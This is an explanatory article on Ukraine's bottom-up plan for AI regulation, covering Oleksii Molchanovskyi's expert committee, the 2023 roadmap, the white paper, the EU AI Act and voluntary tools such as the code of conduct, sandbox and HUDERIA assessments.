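# Oleksii Molchanovskyi and Ukraine's bottom-up plan for AI regulation

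## Molchanovskyi, the expert committee and the 2023 roadmap

Oleksii Molchanovskyi is a Ukrainian data science educator and the director of innovation at the Ukrainian Catholic University, a private university in Lviv. He also chairs the Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine, which advises the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. In October 2023 the ministry published a roadmap for regulating AI, which the committee had helped develop. Under this plan, companies would first get voluntary tools and guidance for two to three years, and Ukraine would then pass a binding law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The ministry calls this a bottom-up approach, and it published the details in a white paper in June 2024. Two years later, the ministry announced that it was moving from self-regulation to drafting the law, as the Judicial and Legal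 Newspaper reported in *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026).

### Molchanovskyi's career

Molchanovskyi came to AI policy from teaching. The Odessa Review profiled him in his mid-thirties, when he was academic director of the university's master's programme in data science. He had taught for nearly a decade at the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute before moving to Lviv in 2015. When planning a year's courses, he started with the curricula of Stanford and other leading schools, then reviewed the plan with executives of Lviv's IT companies. Classes ran for three days every other week so that students could keep their jobs.

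The magazine dates the programme to 2015. iForum's *Oleksii Molchanovskyi* (2023), a speaker's biography for a conference in Kyiv, calls him its founder and says he ran it from 2016 to 2023. According to the biography, he also co-founded Prometheus, a platform for online courses, and by August 2023 was vice dean of the university's Faculty of Applied Sciences. He is Ukraine's nominee on the July 2025 list of the expert advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the report's second edition that the panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy.

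The date Molchanovskyi became chair of the committee is less clear. His predecessor was Vitaliy Goncharuk, an entrepreneur whose company made navigation software for drones and robots. *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation*, Goncharuk's essay on the European Commission website Futurium, lists him as head of the committee in 2020–2022, while a profile titled *Vitaliy Goncharuk* gives 2019 as the start. In August 2023 Goncharuk signed the Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence's *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence* (2023) as head of a working group on defence. The iForum biography, from the same month, lists Molchanovskyi as a committee member for 2020–2022, not as its chair.

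The earliest dated record of Molchanovskyi as head of the expert committee seems to be from a training course that the committee ran with an NGO from 7 to 23 November 2023. He gave the opening lecture, and the University of Lviv's *ADVANCED TRAINING "ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AND THE FUTURE OF EDUCATION"* lists him as head. The ministry had published the roadmap a month earlier. He may well have been head by then, since conference biographies often lag behind events, but the dates don't confirm it.

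There is little public record of Molchanovskyi's views on regulation, and no statement of his on the roadmap has come to light. He has spoken publicly about teaching and the direction of the technology. His iForum talk was titled "The Future of Artificial Intelligence: From Correlation to Causation, Context and Common Sense". dev.ua's *UCU lecturer calls on Ukrainian companies to share their AI implementation cases* quotes a Facebook post in which he described a new introductory course for his master's students. He wanted them to learn how AI affects society and business, what threats it carries and where it might go next, and he called large language models and deep learning "far from the only scenario". He also invited Ukrainian companies to send in real problems, so that students could spend two or three months working out whether AI was worth using on them.

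This suggests that he doubts today's language models are the whole future of the field and thinks beginners should hear about the risks. It doesn't show whether he would want a binding law earlier or later than planned in the roadmap. The ministry, its officials and the lawyers on the committee make the public case for the plan.

### The committee

The committee is older than the roadmap. Its first policy document was a "concept", a statement of goals for developing AI in Ukraine, which the Cabinet of Ministers approved in December 2020. Goncharuk led the committee through the year of public argument before the approval, and he still sounds irritated about it in his essay. He complains that the people trying to regulate AI included many experts on ethics, privacy and human rights but very few who understood in practice how the technology works.

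Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 stopped the policy work. Some members went to the front; others volunteered or advised the military on technology. Goncharuk concluded that small and medium-sized countries should not "blindly copy the legislation of large countries" and should include special wartime regimes in their rules. The roadmap follows his thinking in leaving military AI alone, but it ends in a close copy of EU law.

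The undated *AI Committee* page of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine lists about 35 people as present members. Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics, is co-chair and heads the subgroup on AI regulation, so the legal work falls more directly to him than to Molchanovskyi. Three other subgroups deal with public administration, education, and defence and security. At least six of the ordinary members are lawyers or legal advisers. The rest include professors, founders of AI companies, a technical head at the writing-software company Grammarly and a computer science teacher from a Lviv secondary school. The ministry supplies the secretary and the manager of its own AI unit, and invites anyone who wants to contribute to apply.

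One of the lawyers is Gordiy Rumyantsev, who works for himself on AI and data protection. The Ukrainian original of the white paper, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* (2024), names him as the person responsible for preparing it. (The English version spells him Rumiantsev.)

The committee advises but cannot pass laws, issue binding rules or fine companies. The ministry decides which of the committee's proposals to publish as policy, and an AI law needs a vote in parliament. The committee also drafts documents, usually together with a public body. In Ukrainian Law Firms' *Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, Petro Bilyk, a committee member who heads the AI practice at the law firm Juscutum, gives the example of guidelines on AI in the news media, which the committee drew up with the ministry and the National Council of Television and Radio Broadcasting.

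Several committee members work for companies that an AI law could bind, or for law firms that would advise those companies. This gives the committee practical knowledge that a ministry might otherwise lack. But some members also have a stake in how strict the rules are, so the committee is not neutral in the way a court or regulator is meant to be.

### The European law behind the plan

Ukraine intends to follow Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the EU AI Act. The duties it imposes depend more on how an AI system is used than on the technology inside it, and lawyers usually describe the Act as having four tiers.

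The top tier prohibits a short list of practices, such as building a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, or scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to the second tier, high-risk systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses people for loans or marks students' work, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, its maker must set up a process for managing risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The maker must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. In the third tier, people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes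 must be labelled. Everything else, such as spam filters, counts as minimal risk and carries almost no new duties.

The same model can therefore fall into different tiers depending on its use. A company that uses a language model to draft restaurant menus has few obligations under the Act, while one that uses it to sort job applications has a high-risk system. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have additional duties outside the four tiers. Olena Korvat, a researcher at a Ukrainian institute for innovation law, surveys the legal questions for Ukraine in *Актуальні питання правового регулювання штучного інтелекту*. She counts the ban on unacceptable risks and the strict rules for high-risk systems among the main results of the EU's work.

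For Ukrainian companies, the Act's reach matters as much as its tiers. It covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users outside the EU when people in the EU use the system's output. A Lviv firm that sells hiring software to a German employer must meet the Act's duties as they take effect, whether or not Ukraine has its own AI law. The duties would still apply if the firm kept the software on a server in Lviv and sent the employer only the ranked list of applicants.

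Ukraine's candidacy for EU membership gives it a second reason to care. It applied in February 2022, days after the invasion began, and EU leaders granted it candidate status that June. A candidate has to bring its laws into line with the EU's before it can join, a process called harmonisation. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's roadmap, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*, states that Ukraine will sooner or later have to implement the AI Act as a condition of European integration in the digital sphere. The committee and the ministry still had to work out the timing, and what companies and the state should do in the meantime.

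This carried some risk, because the Act was not yet final in October 2023. EU negotiators reached a political agreement only that December, and the regulation entered into force in August 2024. Since then, the EU's own package for simplifying its digital rules has created further uncertainty around the Act, as Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026) point out in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*.

### Making the roadmap

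Public debate in Ukraine about an AI law began only in 2023, according to Rumiantsev (2024) in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*. Officials had encountered the question in 2020 and 2021, when Ukraine sat on a Council of Europe committee that examined whether Europe needed binding rules for AI. Ukraine's expert committee considered several options, including relying on existing statutes, such as the personal data law, instead of passing a special one. It also pressed for a strategic session with Ukrainian AI companies, which took place before the roadmap came out. The ministry's announcement, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), mentions the session in a single sentence, without giving the date or naming the companies, so it is impossible to tell what they asked for or whether the plan changed as a result.

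Sources differ slightly on who wrote the roadmap. According to the ministry's announcement, business people, scientists and educators from the committee "participated in developing" it. Rumiantsev goes further and credits the committee with developing it. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Roadmap for AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025), submitted by Ukraine's national contact point, lists the ministry and the committee as joint developers. Bilyk writes that the committee presented it "in collaboration with" the ministry. The document, which is short and laid out like a set of slides, lists no author.

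All four accounts come from people at the ministry or the expert committee, and the two that give the committee the leading role come from its own members. The explanation that fits all four is that the two bodies drafted the roadmap together under the ministry's name. None of the accounts singles out Molchanovskyi when describing the drafting.

The ministry announced the roadmap on 6 October 2023 with statements from two officials. Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation, spoke mostly about ambition and the war. "Ukraine should lead the AI trend in the world," he said, giving examples of AI that tracks Russian equipment and troops, helps to shoot down missiles and guides drones to their targets. The plan does not regulate these military uses. He argued only briefly for having rules, saying that work on them "will allow us to move faster in this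 direction". In *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Fedorov gave a more balanced account of the aim, which was to keep the risk of abuse low while the country's technology sector gets as much as it can out of AI.

His deputy, Oleksandr Bornyakov, said the ministry wanted to form "a culture of business self-regulation". It planned voluntary codes of conduct for companies to sign, general and sectoral recommendations on how to prepare for the law, and a white paper explaining "the approach, terms and stages" of regulation to business.

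### The white paper and its legal status

The white paper is dated June 2024, and the American and British aid programmes paid for part of the work. The ministry announced it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024) on 25 June, the same day the EU opened membership negotiations with Ukraine in Luxembourg.

The paper has less authority than its title suggests. A note at the front describes it as "analytical material" that proposes an approach, and adds that it is not an analytical document of public policy in the sense of Ukraine's Law on Law-Making Activity. Its recommendations are therefore not binding, and the ministry can change its mind without amending anything. Existing law still applies, and Rumiantsev reminds companies that the lack of an AI law does not excuse them from the law on personal data.

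The June text was also only a consultation draft. The ministry planned to revise it after receiving comments, and hoped the final version would become an agreed guideline for the state and business and make the rules of the coming years predictable. Kozhukhar and Petrenko were still citing the June 2024 version when they described Ukraine's approach in March 2026.

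## Why the plan puts self-regulation before law

### The two stages

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation describes its roadmap as a gradual move "from less to more". The binding law follows when companies have the tools to prepare for it and existing ways of protecting people's rights and freedoms are no longer enough.

In the two to three years before the law, companies can test future requirements through voluntary codes, guidance, risk assessments and a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for testing products. Meanwhile, the state studies the market and builds a regulator. In the second stage, Ukraine may phase in the AI Act's most demanding provisions, but it does not add requirements from other countries' laws. The stages overlap because work on the bill was due to start in 2024, while the voluntary programme was still running.

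The roadmap has no test for the second condition, such as a number of complaints or a type of harm showing that existing protections had failed. By June 2024, Rumiantsev had written in the white paper that people needed binding rules to protect them from AI's risks, so the need for a law was hardly in dispute inside the ministry. The open questions were whether companies and the state could cope with one and when the EU would insist on it.

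### The argument for waiting

With no public statement on the roadmap from Molchanovskyi, the case for this sequence comes from Rumiantsev and Fedorov.

The plan starts from the premise that membership will require Ukraine to adopt the EU's AI Act sooner or later. Rumiantsev adds that the plan's developers saw "no moral right" to obstruct the country's path into the EU just to give one part of the digital economy an advantage. At a meeting with Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024, EU officials rejected the option of doing nothing until accession, when the Act would apply directly. They wanted a national law and a working supervisory body in place before then, but they set no dates for individual provisions, which left the ministry free to choose the pace.

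Exporters have less freedom because the Act already applies to them. Rumiantsev cites a survey of 219 companies in Ukraine's AI sector, of which 125 had their headquarters abroad and 34 helped to build AI products for or with others. An EU company would hesitate to develop a product with a Ukrainian partner that ignored the Act, since European regulators could impose penalties over the product. He also cites the "Brussels effect", in which companies that sell in several markets often follow EU rules everywhere because it is cheaper than keeping a separate version for each market. He argues that Britain and Japan can write lighter rules because they have large home markets and no plans to join the EU.

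The headquarters figure is weak evidence, since a company with an office in California may have no customers in Europe. In *Адаптація законодавства України до норм EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Hura (2025), a legal scholar at Karazin University in Kharkiv, expects the Brussels effect to be limited because other countries are writing their own rules. But Hura also warns exporters of fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The fines are a good reason to teach companies the Act early, but they don't explain why a company that sells only in Ukraine should have no binding duties in the meantime.

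The ministry justifies putting self-regulation first partly on the grounds that the industry is young. Fedorov wrote that adopting rules quickly is always risky in a fast-moving field, and promised a first stage with no mandatory requirements or penalties. In June 2025 he was blunter, telling a conference that Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to require strict regulation, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025).

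There is little evidence on how much strict rules would slow Ukrainian companies. Hura cites a survey by appliedAI, a German initiative, in which half of AI start-ups thought the Act would considerably slow innovation in Europe. Those start-ups were making a forecast and had an interest in lighter rules, and the effect on Ukrainian firms could be larger or smaller.

The argument about the regulator is stronger. Rumiantsev points out that a ban and a right to sue do little online, where the same harm can happen many times before a court rules. An AI law therefore needs an authority that can quickly order a company to stop. Setting one up would take a separate law, specialists and money. Rumiantsev notes that Britain planned to spend £10 million just on preparing its existing regulators for AI, and thinks Ukraine could not find even a proportionate sum during the war. If parliament passed the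 law anyway, officials could not track down most offenders, let alone fine them. The sandbox is supposed to give future regulators some practice with real products first.

This is the most convincing part of the case, because it doesn't depend on guesses about innovation. But if nobody funds and trains a regulator during the first stage, the same reason for waiting will still apply when that stage ends.

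The last reason is the chance to learn from other countries. Rumiantsev argues that online shopping rules grew out of ordinary trade law and data protection dated back to paper hospital files, but lawmakers have no comparable experience with AI. He calls being among the first countries to regulate it "somewhat bold and misguided" and proposes learning from other people's mistakes. Because the plan commits Ukraine to the EU's model in advance, the country has little room to drop a rule that turns out badly, though it can study how others enforce the Act and which provisions to phase in slowly.

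### What happens to people in the meantime

Before the roadmap came out, the innovation-law researcher Olena Korvat argued against waiting to regulate AI. She was responding to the ministry's position in August 2023, as Bornyakov had described it to Forbes. In her reading, the ministry's leaders were comfortable without a national AI law and wanted foreign companies to test their systems in Ukraine. She called this imprudent. She saw letting leading companies run tests in a country with no safeguards as a failure to act that could seriously harm individuals and the state. She wanted Ukraine to ban AI with unacceptable risk immediately, and to ban high-risk systems until state supervision existed.

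The ministry first points to the existing law on personal data, which gives people a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. Hura compared Ukrainian law with seven of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and found no equivalent for five: risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users and human oversight. Existing laws partly covered the other two, on data quality and on accuracy and security.

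If a bank uses software to refuse loans, a rejected applicant might be able to challenge the decision under the data law. But the software's maker has no duty to check whether its training data represented people like her, or to keep logs that could show what went wrong. She would also have to work out where to complain, because several public bodies share the oversight of AI, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*. In Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI*, Oleksiy Skrypka, whose company EVE.calls signed a voluntary code on AI, says that lenders using credit scoring can reject people because of the type of device they use or the hours when they are active. He says that people are sometimes harmed even when there is no formal violation.

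Rumiantsev's second answer is that a premature law would not help these people much either. He expects companies that have prepared to protect them better than penalties the state can't impose. This is a fairly good objection to Korvat's proposed temporary ban on high-risk AI, which would cover a great many useful products and require officials to decide which ones. It is a weaker objection to her call for an immediate ban on the worst practices, because Parliament could outlaw social scoring without first setting up a sandbox or a system of conformity assessments, and public bodies would probably obey. Rumiantsev argues mainly against importing the whole Act at once, so he leaves this narrower proposal largely unanswered.

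He does offer one interim remedy, in which Ukrainian NGOs would screen complaints about AI platforms and pass the serious ones to the companies, which would give them priority. Two digital rights groups, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, had already agreed to take part. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google together hold 84% of the market for generative AI models and platforms, and Rumiantsev estimates that agreements with them could cover about the same share of possible human rights violations. However, nobody had counted the violations themselves, and a loan applicant's problem may have nothing to do with a chatbot.

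The public leaned towards a law even then. In a Kantar survey that Rumiantsev cites, 45% of Ukrainians thought the country needed one, 14% were against it and 41% were undecided.

### Willing companies and a moving date

Companies can ignore voluntary rules. Oleksandr Krakovetsky, who runs the software company DevRain, raised this problem after 14 Ukrainian companies committed to the voluntary code in June 2025. He told Mezha that the code has no legal force and that ethics has no clear, universal criteria. He would prefer specific standards and control mechanisms, with independent certification for AI that affects people's lives and safety. The companies reply that the code prepares them for the law. They have also promised annual reports, which the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law and an industry association will monitor.

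Rumiantsev concedes much of Krakovetsky's point. He doesn't treat recommendations as an alternative to law, but says that until there is a law, "we do not currently have a better tool". Codes of conduct rely on companies' concern for their reputations, which gives a well-known company like Grammarly a reason to behave well. An obscure lender or recruitment agency has less to lose and may never sign one. Vitek (2025), in *Reviewing Ukraine's Whitepaper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, also observes that the first stage depends heavily on private companies' cooperation because the state has limited resources.

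Delay makes this worse, because a company that expects binding rules in two years has a reason to start preparing but can save the money if it expects another postponement. The first stage should have ended by October 2026 at the latest, counting from the roadmap's publication. The government's action plan scheduled the submission of a bill to the cabinet for the last quarter of 2026, according to Zukh-Kipriianova (2026) of the national intellectual property office.

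The businessman Artem Borodatyuk wants a much longer wait. In dev.ua's *Borodatyuk called on the Ukrainian authorities to postpone strict regulation of AI*, he asks for at least ten years, so that companies are free to do research and develop products. The Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, puts EU standards first but suggests that India's "soft approach" could also be useful to Ukraine.

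The ministry can reply that exporters gain little from a Ukrainian delay, because the EU's deadlines apply to them anyway. Companies that sell only in Ukraine can wait, because only Ukrainian law can bind them.

Setting up the regulator first could make the promise of a law more credible. Hura reports that human rights organisations, which the article doesn't name, want an independent regulator with clear powers from the start, so that the industry can't capture it. Hura supports the ministry's phased approach but proposes, as a compromise, a single body that starts with monitoring, advice and the sandbox, then gradually takes on enforcement. This would still cost money, though a small advisory office is easier to pay for in wartime than a full regulator. Companies could also see the future enforcer develop.

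### Goncharuk's complaint and the military exclusion

Goncharuk, Molchanovskyi's predecessor, makes the opposite objection. In his Futurium essay he argues that piles of documents on AI regulation can't win a war, and that Ukraine needs developed technology, infrastructure and skilled engineers. He wants Western countries to put less emphasis on regulation and more on direct investment. After the 2022 invasion, he writes, private companies and activists did most of the work on Ukraine's military AI, often without regard to privacy requirements, because the goal was to survive. He thinks Ukraine might have done worse on the battlefield if they had followed the law strictly.

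His experience is a serious argument against peacetime rules for military software, but it has little bearing on software that sorts job applications. He was also writing about the 2020 concept and the war, not about the roadmap, whose first stage forbids nothing. His claim that some of the people who delayed the concept were Russian agents is harder to accept, because he neither names them nor gives evidence beyond their later pro-Russian statements. So is his proposal to remove people with conflicts of interest from the regulatory process, which could exclude founders of AI companies such as himself.

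The plan excludes military AI. Fedorov writes in the white paper's foreword that the state should not limit AI products for defence and should introduce more innovations that help to fight the enemy. Rumiantsev says that restricting itself alone would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not adopt similar rules. He thinks only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) can govern military AI effectively, through a new or updated convention with real oversight. The exclusion causes no difficulty with EU membership, because the AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

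The laws of war still apply, so an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether or not software picks the target. But the plan includes no Ukrainian rules on how to test target-recognition software, how much control a person must keep over a strike, or who investigates when a system makes a mistake. A convention could take many years and would do little about the disadvantage Rumiantsev describes unless Russia joined and complied.

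Meanwhile the state is putting more of its AI talent into defence. In March 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a Defense AI Center called "A1". Komersant Ukrainian reports in *AI specialists from the Ministry of Digital Transformation have moved* that the center's leaders, Danylo Tsivok and Dmytro Ovcharenko, previously ran the digital ministry's AI Center of Excellence.

The white paper doesn't define where the defence sector ends. A face recognition system built to identify enemy soldiers could later help police search for suspects, and that civilian use would bring it under the EU's AI Act. Goncharuk saw part of this problem and regretted removing material on defence and cybersecurity from the 2020 concept to satisfy its critics. The wartime regime he wanted would also have needed rules for what happens after the war to personal data collected during it.

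## The voluntary tools of the first stage

### The declaration and the code of conduct

Outside defence, the first stage depends on companies volunteering. On 24 September 2024, nine companies signed the ministry's *Declaration on Self-Regulation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, a short statement of intent with eight aims: managing risks, safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight, raising awareness and respecting intellectual property. They promised only "appropriate efforts" towards these aims. Their most concrete commitment was to assign someone to a group that would try to finish a code of conduct within three months. The ministry said it would support the drafting together with the expert committee and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, according to UNN's *9 Ukrainian IT companies sign a declaration*.

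The group finished on time. The ministry's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024) is dated 16 December 2024 and has 14 signatories, including Grammarly, the software company SoftServe, the taxi app Uklon and the tutoring site Preply. A later memorandum between the companies names the ministry, the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, and the expert committee as the code's initiators. This clearly documents the committee's role, but not what Molchanovskyi contributed as chair. The memorandum doesn't list any company as an initiator. In its 2024 white paper, the ministry had said it didn't want to shape self-regulation from the top down and would offer a code if the industry asked for one. Companies may well have asked. Industry and the initiators also overlap, since a Grammarly employee sits on the committee.

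Each of the code's eight principles consists of a duty and a list of measures that "may" count as meeting it. The human oversight principle requires a company to let people challenge AI decisions that have legal or other significant consequences for them, and to ensure that a human can correct those decisions. A rejected loan applicant would benefit if the lender followed this principle. The code is weaker on the worst practices. It lists refraining from social scoring or real-time face recognition only among the optional measures under fairness, although the general duty to avoid violating human rights might cover both.

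Companies accept all this only as far as their internal policies, confidentiality agreements and other contracts allow. During the initial phase, a company also complies with the code if it carries out at least one of the listed examples in a reporting period and describes it in its report. Read literally, this rule would be met by one cybersecurity training session for staff.

The companies' later memorandum repeats the code's eight principles. Krakovetsky, the software executive who would prefer independent certification, told Mezha that following all of them would make any real project too slow and expensive. He has a point, since the code lists dozens of measures under those principles, but no signatory has to carry out more than one to pass.

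### The self-regulatory organisation

On 30 June 2025, 14 companies signed the memorandum that founded a self-regulatory organisation to oversee the code (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025). The founders are the same companies that signed the code, except that the software company Yieldy replaces one called BlueBird. Each member has one vote in a general assembly. The Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law and the IT Ukraine Association, an industry body, run the secretariat together. The organisation expects most of its funding to come from international donors and joint projects.

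A company can join as a signatory of the code or as a full member with a vote. To become a signatory, it must agree to follow the code and explain how it will do so. It must also meet at least one of four criteria: technical documents for its own AI product, an in-house team of AI specialists, real uses of its AI, or public activity in the field, such as conferences or hackathons. Full members also need a letter of recommendation from an existing member. The four criteria establish that a company works with AI, but they don't test how responsibly it does so.

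Signatories must send the secretariat a report on the previous year by 31 January. The secretariat reviews the reports, can recommend improvements and may carry out audits. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's reporting template, a company states which principles apply to it, which internal documents govern each one and when it last reviewed those documents. The template has a section for next year's plans and an optional one for an outside party who can confirm the information. It does not request proof that staff follow the documents. It also has no field for violations, although the memorandum requires companies to report any they have found. The companies wrote the template themselves, according to IT Ukraine Association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025).

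It is also unclear how much of this the public can see. The association says that each company must report publicly once a year. But under the code, the annual reports go to the signatories, and the public gets separate material, such as blog posts. The first reports, covering 2025, were due at the end of January 2026. Even with a full set of reports, it would be hard to tell whether the code had changed anything, because some members already had their own safeguards. Uklon told Mezha that it had internal policies on AI tools, and SoftServe told the outlet that its security and legal teams check each product before use.

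If a signatory breaks the code, the secretariat can issue a warning, demand corrections and extra reports, or temporarily restrict its membership rights. If the signatory ignores the warning or breaks the code repeatedly, the secretariat can ask the assembly to expel it by a simple majority. The company can defend itself first, and an expelled member has 15 days to appeal, though the same members decide the appeal. There are no fines, and an expelled company can go on selling its product. Any member can propose expelling another, but the memorandum sets out no procedure for a customer who wants to complain.

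The 14 founders include some of the best-known names in Ukrainian technology, but they are few compared with the 219 companies in the AI sector survey that Rumiantsev cited. Some, like Uklon, use AI to run a business in another field.

### The regulatory sandbox

The government approved the sandbox in October 2024 (Komersant Ukrainian, *The government has given the go-ahead to launch Sandbox*, 2024). The ministry and the Ukrainian Startup Fund then recruited experts and built the application system, and opened the sandbox in June 2025.

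Ukrainian teams can apply to the sandbox with a product that uses AI or blockchain, in fields from healthcare to agriculture. They can submit a prototype or even a concept if they include a technical description, according to the ministry's *Sandbox for AI and blockchain solutions*. In December 2025 the government opened the sandbox to sole proprietors and stopped asking for certificates about bankruptcy and tax debts, according to the ministry's *Sandbox is becoming more accessible for developers and startups* (2025). Defence products are also eligible, so a developer of military AI can get advice under a plan that does not otherwise cover military AI.

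The ministry's testing is mostly a free audit. Experts check a product's handling of personal data, its intellectual property and its compliance with the EU AI Act. They can also examine data quality, model design and security, while other experts review the business model. The company gets recommendations and, if the assessment is positive, a result it can show investors. It can also get feedback from the public bodies that regulate its sector. By November 2025 the project had a team of 25, including 11 lawyers and six AI and blockchain specialists, according to the ministry's *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* (2025).

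The ministry advertises the sandbox as free of penalties and legal risks, but its accounts of the first year do not mention any existing law that participants may ignore. Ukraine has no AI law in force, so there are no AI-specific duties to waive. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes in which a public authority supervises the work, can stop testing that poses serious risks, and may not fine a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Experts advise participants in Ukraine's sandbox, but the country does not yet have an AI regulator that could offer the same protection.

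Use of the sandbox has grown quickly from a small base. In November 2025 the ministry had more than 30 applications, and two companies had finished testing. By June 2026 it had more than 80 applications, and 15 companies had finished, according to *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026). The ministry didn't separate AI products from blockchain ones, so the number of AI products tested is at most 15.

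The ministry says that start-ups turned the experts' advice into changes to their products and strategies, but gives no example. One from Artellence, the first company to finish testing, would be useful. According to the ministry's *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox* (2025), the company developed its own face recognition system and analyses huge amounts of data from open sources. An auditor checking such a product against the AI Act would want to know where any database of faces came from, because the Act bans building one by indiscriminate scraping. The ministry's announcement describes the kinds of help Artellence received but not the findings.

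The sandbox offered start-ups confidentiality. "Only the startup has access to the results," Fedorov said at the launch, as quoted in Scroll.media's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation and USF Launch the Sandbox Project*. Companies have good reasons to want that, but the ministry also wanted the sandbox to prepare the state to supervise AI. It now stresses that the experts come from the private sector. If these experts do most of the assessing and the results stay with the start-ups, future regulators will learn much less than the plan assumed.

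The main remedy is a report proposing changes to the law, which the project team must give the cabinet by the end of 2026. Some of it may come late, because a working group on the AI law had already held its first meeting by mid-June, as the financial news site Minfin reported in *Україна розробляє закон про штучний інтелект за стандартами ЄС* (2026).

### Assessing risks with HUDERIA

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for working out how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the method into four parts: an analysis of the system's context, consultation with the people it affects, a fuller assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for reducing them.

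The developer of a tool that fills in doctors' reports automatically, for example, would first describe what the tool does, which patients and staff it affects and who is responsible for it. The developer would then look for risk factors in the hospital setting, in the design and training data, and in the way doctors use the tool, such as whether they check each report. Next would come a list of possible harms, such as a wrong entry in a medical record or a leak of patient data. For each harm, the developer would estimate the probability and the severity, which depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. These estimates determine how much further work the tool needs.

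If the risks justified it, the developer would consult doctors and patients, complete the fuller assessment and decide on safeguards. It would repeat the process when the tool or its surroundings changed. HUDERIA has no legal force, and organisations can change the order of the steps or use only some of them.

Ukraine started testing the method before the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted it in November 2024. The ministry ran the pilot with Juscutum, the law firm where committee member Petro Bilyk works, and American and British aid paid for the pilot. Juscutum's *Responsible AI* (2024) invited companies to a first webinar on 11 September. Each participating company worked through the assessment with a mentor with a legal focus. The products included a video analytics platform, a career-planning tool, a fitness app, an intelligence platform for open-source data and a tool much like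 the one for doctors' reports.

The companies told the organisers that they needed basic training in human rights and more worked examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. They also wanted a tool for checking compliance with the EU AI Act at the same time. Leslie and Klymchuk, in *From Treaty to Practice*, call this feedback "strikingly constructive", but it also points to practical weaknesses in HUDERIA. Severity ratings decide how much scrutiny a product gets, and two start-ups without good examples could rate the same harm very differently. A HUDERIA assessment also doesn't establish a company's duties under the AI Act, which an exporter most needs to know.

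Both writers had a stake in the pilot's success, because Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister and researchers at Leslie's university helped develop HUDERIA. They report no figures on changes to the products.

A fully adapted Ukrainian version of HUDERIA doesn't seem to exist yet. The ministry added HUDERIA to the sandbox's services in August 2025, so participants can use it with expert help. The Council of Europe's undated *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* lists simplified assessment tools, document templates and an AI-assisted prototype as still to come. The assessment had a larger role in the white paper, where it would sort products into low, medium and high impact and help decide which ones entered the sandbox, with priority for the riskier ones. The ministry's current invitation to applicants doesn't mention an impact threshold.

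### Guidance, labels and legal advice

The Ministry of Digital Transformation has delivered more of its guidance, which is non-binding and available to companies without joining anything. In June 2025 it issued general recommendations for developers on data, training and fine-tuning models, choosing a language model, human rights, consumer protection and copyright. An earlier guide, *Human rights in the area of AI* (2024), focuses on personal data. EU4DigitalUA, an EU-backed project, produced it with the ministry and the Ombudsman's office.

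Guidance for particular sectors is partly complete. Kozhukhar and Petrenko list documents for the media, education and the legal profession, and the expert committee helped to draw up the media guidelines. The white paper also gave healthcare and law enforcement as examples, but Kozhukhar and Petrenko's overview doesn't mention either. Mistakes in those two fields can damage people's health or deprive them of their freedom, so guidance is arguably more important there than in newsrooms. The overview gives no figures on how many organisations follow any of the documents.

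Voluntary labelling is further behind. A developer would fill in a web form about its system's training data, algorithms and possible outputs, and could add details on privacy, human monitoring and bias. The site would then generate a label for the developer's website, with a link to the full disclosure. The white paper compares this to food labelling, although AI developers, unlike food producers listing ingredients, would decide how much to reveal. The label would not certify anything. The ministry's timetable, *Regulation*, scheduled work on labelling for 2023–2026, but Kozhukhar and Petrenko still described it only as a white paper proposal in March 2026.

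They described the legal advice platform the same way, and the ministry's timetable has no entry for it. It was meant to help companies that couldn't get into the sandbox. The companies would assess their product's impact on human rights and receive recommendations, which their own lawyers or law firms working for free could carry out. There is probably demand for it, since more than 60 applications to the sandbox had not led to a completed test by June 2026, though some may still have been in progress.

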